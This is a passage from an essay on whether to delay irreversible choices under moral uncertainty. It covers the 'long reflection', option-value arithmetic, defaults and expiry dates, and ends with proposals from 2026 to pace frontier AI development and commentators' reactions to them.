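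Enforcement problems would mostly disappear if the reflection were short. Stocker considers whether a computer could do the reflection quickly. On the figures he uses, a planet-sized machine could take about a millionth of a second to perform as many operations as all the human brains in history. But people would first have to build the machine and take the risks of doing so. He also doubts that philosophy is mostly a matter of computation, since great works may owe both their strengths and their faults to when and where their authors lived.

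*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the related worry that restricting physical progress under MacAskill's proposal could weaken people's reasoning and their capacity for moral progress. If so, a stricter pause would increase s, because fewer people could close off the options, but reduce q, because those who reflected would learn less.

### Values that drift and a debate that never ends

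Hanson describes a possible alternative in his book *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human brains compete for work in a very fast-growing economy. One defender of the long reflection fears that competition and editing would change the values of such minds until little remained of what people care about now, and would accept even an eternal reflection to avoid that. Someone taking Hanson's side replied that such a society would contain more of value than today's world does, and that even without any constraints it would be better than an eternal reflection. Each side judges the drift in values by its own values, so an agent unsure of its values can't simply adopt either answer.

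A long reflection would change values too. Hanson expects people to get used to a world without much change, and many to come to see it as ideal. One reader of Dai's essay observes that the result may also depend on arbitrary details, such as the order in which people study things. Two people who set out to learn everything before deciding what is right may end up disagreeing fiercely if one starts with world history and the other with Eastern philosophy.

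Hanson's most serious worry is that the reflection might never end. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going by refusing to agree. Stocker suspects that people who enjoyed a 10,000-year philosophical project might see no reason to stop. He also doubts that there is one answer to find. He borrows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's idea that good ways of life can exclude each other. For instance, people have known for two thousand years that classical and Christian ideals conflict, and they haven't reconciled them.

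Reflection could be useful even if it only ruled options out. Another reader of Dai's essay thinks a person's values can develop in several legitimate ways, and in some illegitimate ones. A sound process should reject slavery and avoid cults, but it may not matter exactly how libertarian its conclusions are. People who accept this could stop reflecting once they had excluded the worst options, without first agreeing on the best.

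One defender of waiting has a reply to the complaint that it is unrealistic. Launching a superintelligence with the values of 2025 might be an existential catastrophe by the standards people would later reach. If so, the defender argues, Bostrom's reasoning in 2003 supports waiting thousands of years before launching one. The defender concedes that humanity may never be capable of the necessary coordination. Critics sometimes confuse the question of whether a wise society would wait with the question of whether ours should try to. A failed attempt could leave behind a world government without the reflection that was supposed to justify it.

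### When doing nothing closes the options

Waiting doesn't always preserve what an agent is waiting to decide about. In the earlier example of the valley with the rare plant, waiting ten years was worth $14 million and flooding now was worth $13 million. Now suppose an invasive weed has a probability w of killing the plant during those ten years. The government benefits from having waited only if the drug works and the plant survives, so waiting is worth

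14 − 3w

and the government should flood the valley now if w is above one third. But if the weed has an even chance of killing the plant, and the government can prevent this by weeding, it should weed and wait, as long as weeding costs less than $1 million. Leaving the valley alone would be the worst of these three plans.

How much an agent loses when an option closes also depends on what happens instead. The calculation at the start assumed that an agent that can no longer act ends up with 0. But a rival may perform the act while the agent is still thinking, or delay may lead to something worse than either choice. The table shows how high s must be to justify waiting in each case.

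| Chance that study settles the question | If the agent then gets 0 | If someone else performs the act | If something worth −10 happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50% | 25% | 81% |
| 75% | 60% | 33% | 87% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 93% |

An agent that expects someone else to perform the act anyway has less to lose by waiting, since its expected value is 2 either way. It should be much more careful about waiting if delay could lead to a bad outcome it would never have chosen. Staying on Earth to reflect might be an example. One critic points out that if most dangers to humanity are local, staying in one place to think about them could be riskier than spreading to other stars.

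Hanson's argument about small changes also applies to inaction. A society that makes no momentous decision for 50 years will still have raised two generations of children, built cities and adopted new habits, and it may have ruled out options it never discussed. In the forum discussion, one participant suggested that a long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse, as long as they are reversible in principle. Someone replied that nearly everything short of extinction is reversible in principle, given enough resources, so this rule would exclude very little.

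### Delays that end by themselves

The director told her lawyer to sign for the clinics after a month unless he hears otherwise, which sets both a deadline and a default. The default greatly affects whether waiting is worthwhile. In the +10/−10 example, the 25 per cent threshold for q assumed a safe option and an agent that acts whenever study fails to settle the question. If the agent instead refrains when study fails, waiting is worth only 6q − 1, and q must be above 50 per cent for waiting to be better than acting now. A long reflection that continues until nearly everyone agrees to end it also defaults to refraining.

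An agent deciding alone should choose as its default whatever it would do if it had to decide today. But when several people share the decision, a default of acting lets anyone who wants the act to go ahead get their way by keeping the question unsettled until the deadline.

People can also give a restriction an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they renew it. This deals with Hanson's worry about a small group that refuses to end the reflection, but if renewal needs a strong consensus, a small group can end it early. Suppose a ban comes up for renewal once a century, with a 99 per cent chance of renewal each time. It would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 renewals. Expiry dates therefore seem better suited to delays of years or decades than to delays of millennia.

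An agent can also try things on a small scale. One of Dai's readers proposes "inching forward a bit", seeing what happens and deliberating before the next step, beginning with changes that almost nobody considers wrong, such as ending poverty. The same reader imagines a student who trains for more than ten years to become a doctor because it would make her parents proud, then discovers in her first month of work that she hates it. She might have found this out much sooner by helping in a hospital for a few weeks. But trials are less useful for learning about moral principles. People could learn from a small settlement on another planet what life there is like, but not whether it is good to create more people. And if Hanson is right, a series of small steps may be as hard to reverse as one large one.

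The delays now under discussion in the AI industry are very short by comparison. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "an extra year or two" before AI systems reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He wants to use the time for technical safety work and public debate. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the systems were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. In the terms used here, he believes that q has risen since then.

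Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeated that stopping or pausing AI development would be neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposed instead that companies wait 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable system before using it to improve later ones. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait. It has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. The delay therefore has a set review date, but Anthropic itself will judge whether the progress is good enough.

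Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. In his group's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. Lifland says the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop. He likens Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

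For an agent unsure of its values, a delay of a year or two is still easier to justify than a long reflection. The technology discussed earlier has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Even for someone who cares only about people now alive, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces that chance to about 18.4 per cent, and a ten-year delay if it reduces it to about 11.5 per cent. A 10,000-year delay could not be worthwhile for that person, however safe it made the technology, because everyone now alive would have died before the technology arrived.
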